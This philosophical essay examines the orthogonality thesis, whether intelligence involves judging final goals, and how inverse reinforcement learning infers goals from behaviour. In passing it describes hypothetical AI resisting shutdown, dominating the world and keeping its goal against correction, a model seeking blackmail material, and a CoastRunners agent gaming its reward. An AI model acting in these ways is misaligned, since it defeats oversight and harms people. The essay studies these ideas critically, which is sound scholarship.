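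The account is least convincing when one system is far ahead of another. Barack and Jaegle consider the objection that an AI might surpass the smartest human at every task that people now do. They reply that people living alongside such an AI would have it as part of their context, so comparing it with people who lacked its help would be unfair. That reply is reasonable if the AI does what people ask, but if it had a different goal and refused to help, people would have to manage without it, and the comparison would be fair.

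## Whether judging goals is part of intelligence

None of these measures credits an agent for asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. Someone who spent forty years counting sand could get full marks if they planned it flawlessly. Whether the measures miss something depends on what practical reasoning, the reasoning that leads to action, can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* discusses whether the norms of such reasoning help people reflect critically on their ends or are "exclusively instrumental".

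### Making a vague end precise

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. In his 1962 paper *Deliberation is of Ends*, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai replied that people who weigh means are usually weighing ends too, because two ways of reaching the same result differ in their other consequences. David Wiggins thought Aristotle had meant that people deliberate about whatever contributes to an end, whether by causing it, as a drug causes pain relief, or by being part of it, as a walk along the cliffs is part of a good holiday. For Wiggins, working out what an end consists of is an intellectual problem that requires practical wisdom.

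Suppose a woman has two free weeks in June and wants a good holiday. She can't start looking for means yet, because "a good holiday" is too vague to plan for. She considers a beach, then remembers that she was bored by the third day last year. A tour of five cities would be interesting, but she has been tired since the winter, and she misses a friend who has moved to the mountains. She decides that a good holiday this year would be a slow one with that friend, with some walking. Now she can compare trains. Until then, she was working out what would count as a good holiday, which is different from finding out how to get one.

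The philosopher Henry Richardson extends this idea to ultimate ends, or final goals. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he asks how someone can make an end more specific without doing so arbitrarily, given that other ends, some of them conflicting, bear on the choice. The woman's decision isn't arbitrary, because she takes account of her tiredness, her friendship and last year's boredom. Richardson also uses examples to answer the sceptic who says that ordinary people never deliberate as far as an ultimate end. The examples can show that such reasoning is possible, though not that most people do it.

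An instrumentalist, who thinks that practical reason only finds means, can reply that the woman already wanted rest, company and a change of scene. "A good holiday" was her label for whatever would satisfy those wants, and she worked out which trip would satisfy them best. This reply is convincing if the wants are definite, but "rest" and "company" are nearly as vague as "a good holiday". At some point she has to settle something her wants leave open, and another woman with the same wants and information might settle it differently without making a mistake. The instrumentalist can call that last step a choice and deny that it is reasoning, and much of the dispute is about which it is.

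People can also acquire new ends. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation that argues against instrumentalism, proposes that people can learn what is desirable in itself by attending to what gives them pleasure. If the woman finds in the mountains that she loves walking, walking may become a new end for her. An instrumentalist could say that she wanted pleasure all along and has found another source of it. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Christine Korsgaard (1999) recalls Bishop Butler's old objection to this, that a thing can't satisfy us unless we want it for its own sake.

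Some of this also applies to machines. A machine with an exact utility function doesn't need to make its goal more precise, but one whose goal was simply to make paperclips would have to decide whether a clip too weak to hold paper counts. That would take some skill in deliberating about ends. However skilled the machine was, it would still be deciding what a paperclip is, which wouldn't lead it to care about anything else. The orthogonality thesis is at risk only if reasoning can replace one end with another.

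### Does a norm about means need a norm about ends?

Korsgaard makes a more ambitious argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). Most philosophers accept that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. Korsgaard argues that the requirement they accept can't exist by itself.

Korsgaard starts from the idea that a norm can guide people only if they can violate it. Suppose that a man's end is whatever he wants most, and that what he does shows what he wants most. If he says he wants to save his tooth but never goes to the dentist, either he doesn't know that going would help or he doesn't really want to save the tooth. In neither case has he broken the rule that he ought to take the means to his ends. Telling him that he ought to go would only predict that he will go once he understands his situation. To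 be able to break the rule, he must be committed to saving the tooth even when he would rather stay at home. Korsgaard thinks that such a commitment needs a source of authority, which requires norms about which ends to adopt. She concludes that the view that reason requires only taking the means to our ends is "incoherent".

In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), the philosopher Donald Hubin defends the instrumentalist. He agrees that a rule nobody can break is trivial, and compares it to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who looks up the time of sunset in an almanac and then orders the sun to set at that time. But he blames the triviality on the doctrine of revealed preference, which says that preferring something is nothing more than choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Instrumentalists can drop that doctrine. If a desire is a state of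 mind that a person's actions can fail to serve, the man can want to save his tooth and irrationally stay at home, and instrumentalists need no further norm about ends. Hubin also thinks it is a misunderstanding to demand reasons for ultimate ends from instrumentalists.

Another difficulty for Korsgaard is that people can be very effective at pursuing ends they believe to be bad. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this "cleverness". This ability is hard to explain if adopting an end means endorsing it.

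Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument is about what agents ought to do. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* points out that how to achieve something is a theoretical question about what is true. A system could be excellent at answering such questions and acting on the answers without being under any obligation. So her argument doesn't apply to Bostrom's description of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, though it does apply to his description of it as "something like instrumental rationality" if rationality involves requirements.

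In her 2024 paper *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard argues that anything that truly acts is bound by both the rule about taking the means to one's ends and the moral law. On this view, a paperclip-maker that acted immorally would be violating a law that binds it, as people often do. We could criticise it for that, but it would be no worse at making paperclips.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon apply the question about ends to the following argument for existential risk, the risk that AI will lead to human extinction:

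1. AI systems may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it has to mean general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest", and this breadth makes the loss of control plausible. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, which can serve any goal because it doesn't include questioning goals. Because the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't repair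 the argument, because the second premise would then hold only for that part.

The obvious remedy is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the second premise hard to believe. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a much more intelligent being should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies this, they say, must claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but don't, never change their goals as a result, or change them without acting on the change. They think human experience refutes all four claims, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

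The fact that some people sometimes give up a goal doesn't show that every highly intelligent agent would. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agents would not. Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's claim is about which final goals an intelligent agent can have. An agent could be very good at thinking about ethics and still have a strange goal.

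If the single meaning is instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise. The game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero play far better than people, but nobody fears that they will take over the world. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine that becomes dangerous once it realises that it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine would have to change its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant, to include more than the board. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence.

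Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive, and his problem remains much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is and which goals matter as the battle changes, and she may withdraw and lose the battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that threatened humanity would have to resemble the general, and they ask why a machine that could redefine its problem so freely would not also question its highest goal.

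But everything the general does in this example serves the goal of winning the war. When she gives up the battle, she abandons an instrumental goal, much as a chess player sacrifices a piece. She would be judging her final goal, or something closer to it, only if she asked whether the war was worth winning, and a general can fight brilliantly without asking that. The example shows that dangerous machines would need wide frames, but not that a wide frame comes with a willingness to revise final goals.

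### What a Go-playing machine could think

To show that the dividing line is arbitrary, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved system whose goal is to win at Go. They list four thoughts the system is supposed to be capable of and ten it is not. The table paraphrases the four and some of the ten.

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
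| I can't win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would make me likelier to win | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |
| | Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones |
| | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |

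Several thoughts in the right-hand column would be useful to a purely instrumental agent. The thought that world domination would cause suffering is largely a prediction, and a machine that couldn't make it would be bad at anticipating resistance. The machine would also have reason to keep its goals consistent, since an agent with conflicting goals can waste effort undoing its own work. The full list includes the thought that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided. To understand people, the machine would need to know that stabbing hurts them, whether or not it agreed that stabbing should be avoided.

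Häggström deals with the remaining value judgements by separating two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all and a superintelligence can do whatever people can. The thoughts need not all be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes it harder to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

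Whether the machine should accept that killing all humans has "negative utility" therefore depends on what the phrase means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false when the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine could readily agree. Häggström expects it to answer "Yes, but so what", because its only goal is winning.

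This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, at least for an agent with a single fixed goal. The machine can have all the thoughts on the list, but only those that affect its chances of winning change what it does. Häggström goes further and suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a sign that we are confused about what we want. The closest human parallel he can think of to a superintelligent maximiser's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

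### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's four claims need separate answers. He rejects the claim that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, because that inability would contradict the definition of superintelligence. He also rejects the claim that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because in AI theory an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, and says the answer may depend on its design. He thinks the remaining claim, that reflection wouldn't change its goals, is true in most situations.

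His reason is a standard argument for goal preservation. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. It will switch only if

EU(switch) > EU(keep)

with the utilities on both sides measured in paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal. How much good the new goal would do for ecosystems doesn't enter into the comparison.

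The same reasoning can lead the machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the machine and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Refusing would leave almost no paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. He notes that the machine would do this under either of the two classical versions of decision theory, but apparently not under a newer one designed partly to make agents resist blackmail.

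The argument depends on how the agent is built. Müller and Cannon mention that formal decision theory allows an agent to update its utilities without changing its probabilities. A paperclip-maker keeps its goal because it judges everything by paperclips, and greater intelligence only makes it better at doing so. But an agent with several ends can judge one of them by the others. The woman might give up her holiday altogether if her mother fell ill, judging only by what she already cares about. Häggström allows that people may not have final goals at all, so we may learn little from his argument about minds like ours.

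### Could an agent ever give up a final goal on reflection?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip-maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its final goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a goal that is worthier by some deeper standard, and then pursue that".

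This answer makes it hard to see what could count against the claim that agents don't give up final goals on reflection. If the machine keeps making paperclips, it has kept its goal, and if it stops, then by this answer it had the longer goal and has kept that.

Korsgaard attacks a similar argument in *The Myth of Egoism*. Some people who believe that everyone wants their own greatest satisfaction say that a heroin addict doesn't "really want" the heroin, because he would stop wanting it if he thought clearly. She grants that clear thinking might change his desires, but argues that deliberation would then have reshaped them, and that it is a mistake to suppose his "real" desires already matched the outcome beforehand. Häggström similarly supposes that the machine's original goal already matched the result of its reflection.

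Hubin shows how easily any behaviour can be interpreted as maximising utility. At an imaginary spa, Arnold pays a dollar to enter the jacuzzi, then a dollar each for the sauna, the pool and a return to the jacuzzi. Nobody thinks him irrational, because he enjoys the variety. But a person who pays to exchange C for B, B for A and A for C behaves in the same way, and ends up with what they had at the start and less money. An observer who considers only behaviour can't rule out that this person may have wanted to own each thing for a while. Hubin concludes that if behaviour defines preference, nobody can fail to maximise their own utility.

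His remedy is to stop defining preferences by behaviour, and it could help Häggström too. In the Kebnekaise story, the captor reads the machine's final goal in its source code. Suppose the code contained a rule for counting paperclips and nothing about worthier goals. Suppose also that the machine deleted the rule after reading moral philosophy, with no paperclips to gain. That would be evidence that it had given up its final goal on reflection. Häggström could say that whatever led it to delete the rule was also part of its goal, but then even the code could never provide evidence against his view.

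If nobody can read an agent's goals, its conduct before the change could be evidence of what they were. A machine that wanted only paperclips, and expected moral philosophy to convert it, would have reason to avoid the subject, while a machine with the longer goal would have reason to study it. If a machine locked away its philosophy books, later read one by accident and then gave up paperclips, the longer goal would fit its history badly. A defender of the claim could add a clause to the goal about locking books away, and further clauses as needed. So behaviour can count against the claim only if people agree beforehand on how contrived a goal they will accept.

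### If there are moral facts

Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. That assumption could fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true in a suitable form: moral realism, a version of cognitivism on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, and a version of internalism on which any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, most of his argument fails, and the paperclip-maker can be expected to change its goal.

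He is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested that if people could choose the machine's values, they might let it use almost the whole accessible universe for this and keep the Milky Way for themselves.

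Müller and Cannon consider whether someone could save the orthogonality thesis by holding that no goal is better than any other. They object that warnings about existential risk would then express only the speaker's own ethics, and no one could discuss whether another ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts moral realism but still debates ethics almost daily.

Goals and intelligence could also be partly independent, a position between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goal could settle at almost any point, and the Tall Order implies that it could settle at only one. There might instead be a moderate number of such points. Designers would then have some influence over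 where a machine's goal settled, but they couldn't give it just any goal and expect that goal to last.

### Whether narrow skill already involves values

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence and reject it for general intelligence. Danaher had challenged Bostrom's narrow definition more directly in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He called Bostrom's refusal to discuss thicker notions of rationality "a dubious definitional game". He suspected that someone very skilled at prediction and planning couldn't remain indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, which would mean that the narrow skill brings some reasonable aims with it. He also thought that means-ends reasoning must include the ability to form accurate beliefs, presumably including moral ones.

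Danaher's point about Tuesdays would be serious if it were right, but he doesn't identify the failure of skill, and he admits that it is hard to assess in the abstract whether someone like Parfit's man is possible. His point about beliefs is stronger, because poor beliefs lead to poor plans, but it threatens the thesis only if accurate moral beliefs also motivate whoever holds them.

Danaher also noted that reflection might leave an agent with no final goals. Education teaches people to question their assumptions and projects. If nihilism is true, and intelligence makes this more apparent, a very intelligent agent might see every goal as open to question. He thought this could support "a kind of" orthogonality thesis, since the agent might then adopt any goal, though not as a final one.

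In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan denies that intelligence can be reduced to performing well at achieving one's goals. One counterexample is a homeowner who makes a lot of money because local prices happen to rise. This counts against defining intelligence as success, as Armstrong's "efficiency" sometimes seems to do, but not against Bostrom's definition of it as a capacity for reasoning, because the lucky owner didn't use that capacity. Guan instead proposes that intelligence arises from a network of motivations together with the ability to adapt. Changes of motivation would then be part of intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis would need a different word for skill at achieving goals.

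*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues in more detail that skill at choosing means already depends on values. No agent can examine every consequence of every possible plan. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways. The paper argues that living things cope because their values act as "relevance filters". An animal notices food and danger and ignores most of the background. The bitterness of a berry, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous.

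The paper concludes that an agent with a single rigid goal would be overwhelmed. A paperclip-maker that tried to list everything that might get in its way would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then the side effects of every remedy. Replacing wood with metal to keep out termites, for example, would create a rust problem. If this is right, it undermines Bostrom's idea that the same general planning skill could serve any goal, because an agent with only one value would lack what it needs to plan.

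The argument shows that planners need a way to decide what deserves attention. But "value" can mean either how promising a step is for some goal or what is worth pursuing for its own sake. A chess program has to judge which positions are promising, and it can do this solely by how likely they are to lead to a win. A paperclip-maker could likewise learn that termites affect its paperclip production and nesting birds usually don't. It would need thousands of judgements about what is relevant, and it could base all of them on what helps it make paperclips.

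The paper argues that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn to continue texts written by people who mostly respected ordinary morality. It puts the probability that such a model would propose making paperclips out of people at zero. But it also warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and says developers need guardrails against this. So by the paper's own account, the values that help a model find relevant steps don't reliably rule out immoral ones.

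Müller and Cannon would expect a highly intelligent system to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes language models as remarkably intelligent but says they have no inherent values with which to choose their own goals, since their users supply the goals. If that is accurate, these systems are already very intelligent without being able to judge final goals for themselves.

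## Inferring skill and goals from behaviour

To tell whether an agent has given up a final goal, an observer must know what the goal was, and for most agents the main evidence is their behaviour. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to infer goals from behaviour, but they have usually had to assume something about the agent's competence first.

### A dollar if it rains

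Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether she gets a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it stays dry. The obvious conclusion is that she gives rain a probability of 1/2. But she may give it a probability of 1/3 and value a dollar twice as much in the rain, because she walks home on dry days and needs the bus fare on wet ones. The two offers are then worth the same to her:

1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1

Bets like these reveal only the product of how likely she thinks each kind of weather is and how much a dollar would be worth to her in that weather. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits her choice if we adjust the values to match.

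In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure belief and desire together. He assumed that people act so as to maximise expected utility, and his method can be set out in three steps:

1. Find something the woman doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. If she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails, she gives heads a probability of 1/2.
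2. Use the coin to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D.
3. Use the utilities to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A if it rains and C if it doesn't, her probability of rain is (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)).

Ramsey's prizes are whole courses of events, so a dollar on a wet day and a dollar on a dry day count as different prizes. The woman's choices between coin tosses can therefore show what she wants. Suppose she can choose between two tosses. In the first, heads brings rain and a dollar, and tails brings a dry day and no dollar. In the second, heads brings rain and no dollar, and tails brings a dry day and a dollar. If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, she is indifferent. If it is worth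 twice as much in the rain, she prefers the first toss. But nobody can make it rain when a coin lands heads, so Ramsey had to imagine an experimenter with the power of the Almighty.

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out a more practical theory in 1954, but it yields a single set of probabilities only if each prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens, which his conditions on choice don't guarantee. If we double the utility of everything that happens in the rain, halve the weight on rain and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the theory predicts exactly the same choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that some of these descriptions are not psychologically equivalent, even though they determine the same preferences. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely would probably give a friend different advice about a picnic than someone who thinks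 it is an even chance. The distinction between probabilities and utilities also matters in medicine, where a good decision arguably combines the doctor's probabilities with the patient's values.

Economists have found cases in which choices do reveal both. One is when people can influence how likely an event is. Another is when they follow certain rules other than expected utility, such as judging each bet by the least favourable of several forecasts, though the observer then has to know which rule they follow.

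In all these methods, the rule of choice is also an assumption about skill. If the woman miscalculated, Ramsey's method would record the error as an odd belief or an odd taste. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On that reading, it is unclear what the probabilities would describe in someone who doesn't maximise expected utility.

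An observer who knows an agent's goal can infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. If a player had secretly wanted to lose, the researchers would have attributed very strange beliefs about tennis to that player.

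### Charity and the intentional stance

The philosopher Donald Davidson saw a similar trade-off in language. If a stranger points at a goat and says an unfamiliar word, the word may mean "goat", or it may mean "sheep" and the stranger has mistaken the goat for one. According to Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by the interpreters' own standards. He thought nobody could interpret anyone without this assumption. The principle also applies to desires, because an interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that make most of a person's actions reasonable.

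Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" applies the same idea to animals and machines. An observer works out what a system ought to want and what it ought to believe in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally. People who play against a chess computer do this when they expect it to find the best move, though they know nothing about its program. The method works while the computer plays well, but when it blunders, its opponent has to think about how the program works or suppose that it had a different goal. As Matuschak summarises Dennett's view, whether a system has a goal depends on the relationship between the system and the observer.

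Davidson presumes that people are competent because we couldn't interpret them otherwise, and Dennett because the presumption usually predicts their behaviour well. These are good reasons to presume competence in general, but they don't settle what to presume about someone who loses a particular game of chess. A charitable onlooker could decide that the loser was a strong player who wanted to lose, or a sensible person who wanted to win but had never learned to play well.

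### Working back to a reward function

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's objective from its actions. Rawat and Rust report that its largest published application used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

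Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that two reward functions can lead to exactly the same optimal policy, in which case no amount of watching can distinguish them. Imagine a traveller who has to finish a trip at home, gets 50 euros on entering Rome, and has to pay it back on leaving. The payments cancel out, so the traveller takes the same route as someone who gets no money. The general form of this trick is

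r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r(s, a) is the original reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The function h can assign any number to each state, like the 50 euros for being in Rome, and E stands for its expected value after the action. The factor β is how much a reward on the next step is worth compared with one now. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, in the standard model, behaviour can identify rewards only up to changes of this kind, however much data there is.

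The ambiguity is harmless until circumstances change. If a strike stopped all trains out of Rome, the traveller would keep the 50 euros, and the two reward functions would predict different trips. Rawat and Rust also give a more extreme example, using a model where people choose with some randomness. If one sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, then whatever the person does is optimal.

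According to Rawat and Rust, observing the same agent in two environments that work differently enough can determine its rewards up to a constant. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives the environment from an agent's goal and policy, and finds that this requires seeing the agent's policy for several goals. The paper compares this with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from the environment and the policy. Someone who knows only the policy lacks both the goal and the model of the environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's picture of the world remains after observing its behaviour, and what range of actions an AI system might therefore take in new conditions.

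These results about rewards depend on the agent being optimal, or nearly optimal in some specified way. If the traveller might be bad at reading maps, an odd route could reflect either a taste for scenery or a wrong turn.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who knows nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with a policy π if

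p(R) = π

Even an observer who already knows the whole policy must still split it into the right planner and the right reward function.

It turns out that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Take any R, and let p be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. This planner looks like a cheat, but less obviously artificial pairs cause the same trouble. In the lost game of chess, suppose that the player threw the game away as efficiently as possible, always choosing the move most likely to lose. At least three pairs fit:

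| Planner | Reward function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the best move for its goal | 1 for losing, −1 for winning | Plays the losing moves |
| Always picks the worst move for its goal | 1 for winning, −1 for losing | Plays the losing moves |
| Has a fixed reply to every position, whatever the goal | 0 for everything | Plays the losing moves |

The perverse planner in the middle row perfectly pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given. Here it is given the opposite of the perfect planner's goal, so the two reversals cancel out and both planners behave the same way.

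All three pairs predict the same move in every position, so if the onlooker watches another thousand games, each pair will correctly predict another thousand losses. More games can only improve the onlooker's knowledge of π, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result for an observer who already knows all of π.

Few people lose as efficiently as this, but any mixture of good and bad moves can be explained in a similar way. If the reward is 1 for whatever move the player actually makes and 0 for every other move, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward, then the player has never made a mistake under this description.

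The pairs imply different ways to help. A friend who whispered good moves would give the second player what it wants but spoil the game for the first. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some compatible reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

They treat their result as a case of Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is loose, because what someone wants is a fact about that person, and an observer can get it wrong without making any error about morality. The result still limits measurement, because even complete knowledge of what people do isn't enough to determine what they are trying to do.

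### Occam's razor

Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations because simpler ones are available. A preference for simplicity also rescues learning from the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and their argument goes as follows:

1. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a short program for the pair gives a short program for the policy.
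2. The contrived pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. To describe the fixed habit, one writes out the program for the policy, adds an instruction to ignore the reward function, and sets the reward to zero.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols. Any sensible account of a person is therefore about as simple as one on which the person wants the exact opposite and always works against it.

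These steps assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Another language could abbreviate the correct pair to a single symbol, but only someone who already knew the correct pair could choose that language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the habit, because the habit takes no longer to run than the policy does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would call reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to include how far each action falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the habit only has to reproduce the payments, but a reasonable pair must also specify how much of each payment was a mistake.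 People disagree about such judgements. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument. The shortest program for a strong player's moves would probably contain a search for good moves and a rule for what counts as good. The supposed habit could then contain the real planner and the real goal without labelling them as such. But the observer wants to know which part is the planner and which is the goal, and simplicity gives no reason to call any part of the program the goal. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the habit, simplicity would not favour either.

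### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's aims and errors.

The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality. People tend to choose the better option, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of choosing option a is

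P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

where Q(a) is the long-run value of the option to the person, σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the options b. This rules out the planner that always picks the worst move. If a player makes losing moves far more often than winning ones, the model implies that the player prefers to lose.

Even so, the formula doesn't separate skill from strength of desire. Doubling σ and every Q leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a careful person with a mild preference behaves just like a careless person with a strong one. An observer has to assume how careful someone is to work out how much they want something.

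The model also gives the wrong preferences for people who keep making the same mistake. Suppose a man would be happier, by his own standards, if he went running after work, but he puts it off and sits on the sofa on 73 evenings out of 100. An observer using the model with σ set to 1 would infer that the sofa is worth ln(73/27), or about 1 unit, more to him than running. Another thousand evenings like these would make the observer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

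Researchers have built some of these habits into their models, including impatience and attitudes to risk. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, and they don't expect anyone to produce a model with no errors. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, but Skalse and Abate report that this has run into serious practical difficulties.

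Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling demonstrators' mistakes in detail. For each person who demonstrates a task, the observer states a limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function under which all the limits hold. Each new demonstrator can only narrow this set. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the method can recover the reward functions that fit an ideal performer, even if none of them is close to ideal.

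This is how an onlooker who knows that a chess player is strong can infer that a string of losses was deliberate. The inference works only if the limits are right. On Kim and colleagues' scale, a limit of 1 excludes nothing, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. No limit excludes a reward function that values everything equally, because no behaviour can fall short by that standard. The method therefore needs separate information about skill to infer goals from behaviour.

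### Changing the incentives

The onlooker could also offer the chess player £1,000 to win. If the player then wins ten games in a row against the same opponent, it is hard to believe that they are a weak player who had been trying to win all along, because people rarely win ten games by accident. If the player keeps losing, the onlooker learns much less, because the player may be unable to win or may care more about the child across the board than about £1,000.

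Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies. Someone who wanted to win, wanted even more to avoid being paid, and always acted against those wants would also have lost before the offer and won after it. The player's complete policy includes the response to every bribe, so the offer reveals more of the policy but not how to divide it into skill and goals. But we can rule out such a perverse player with the modest assumption that people don't consistently work against their own interests. Without the bribe, we couldn't have used that assumption to tell whether the player was weak or losing deliberately. Experimenters rely on this advantage when they vary the rewards they offer to animals and people.

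### How the agent was made and what is inside it

An observer does not always need to infer the goal. Armstrong distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers write into a machine and the machine follows, from a descriptive one, which an observer uses to summarise an agent's preferences. When the function is prescriptive, the observer can read the goal in the program and judge the machine's skill by its results.

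Knowing how a system was trained can help in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Someone who assumed it was trying to finish the race would think it incompetent, but someone who knew that its training rewarded points would see that it was doing very well.

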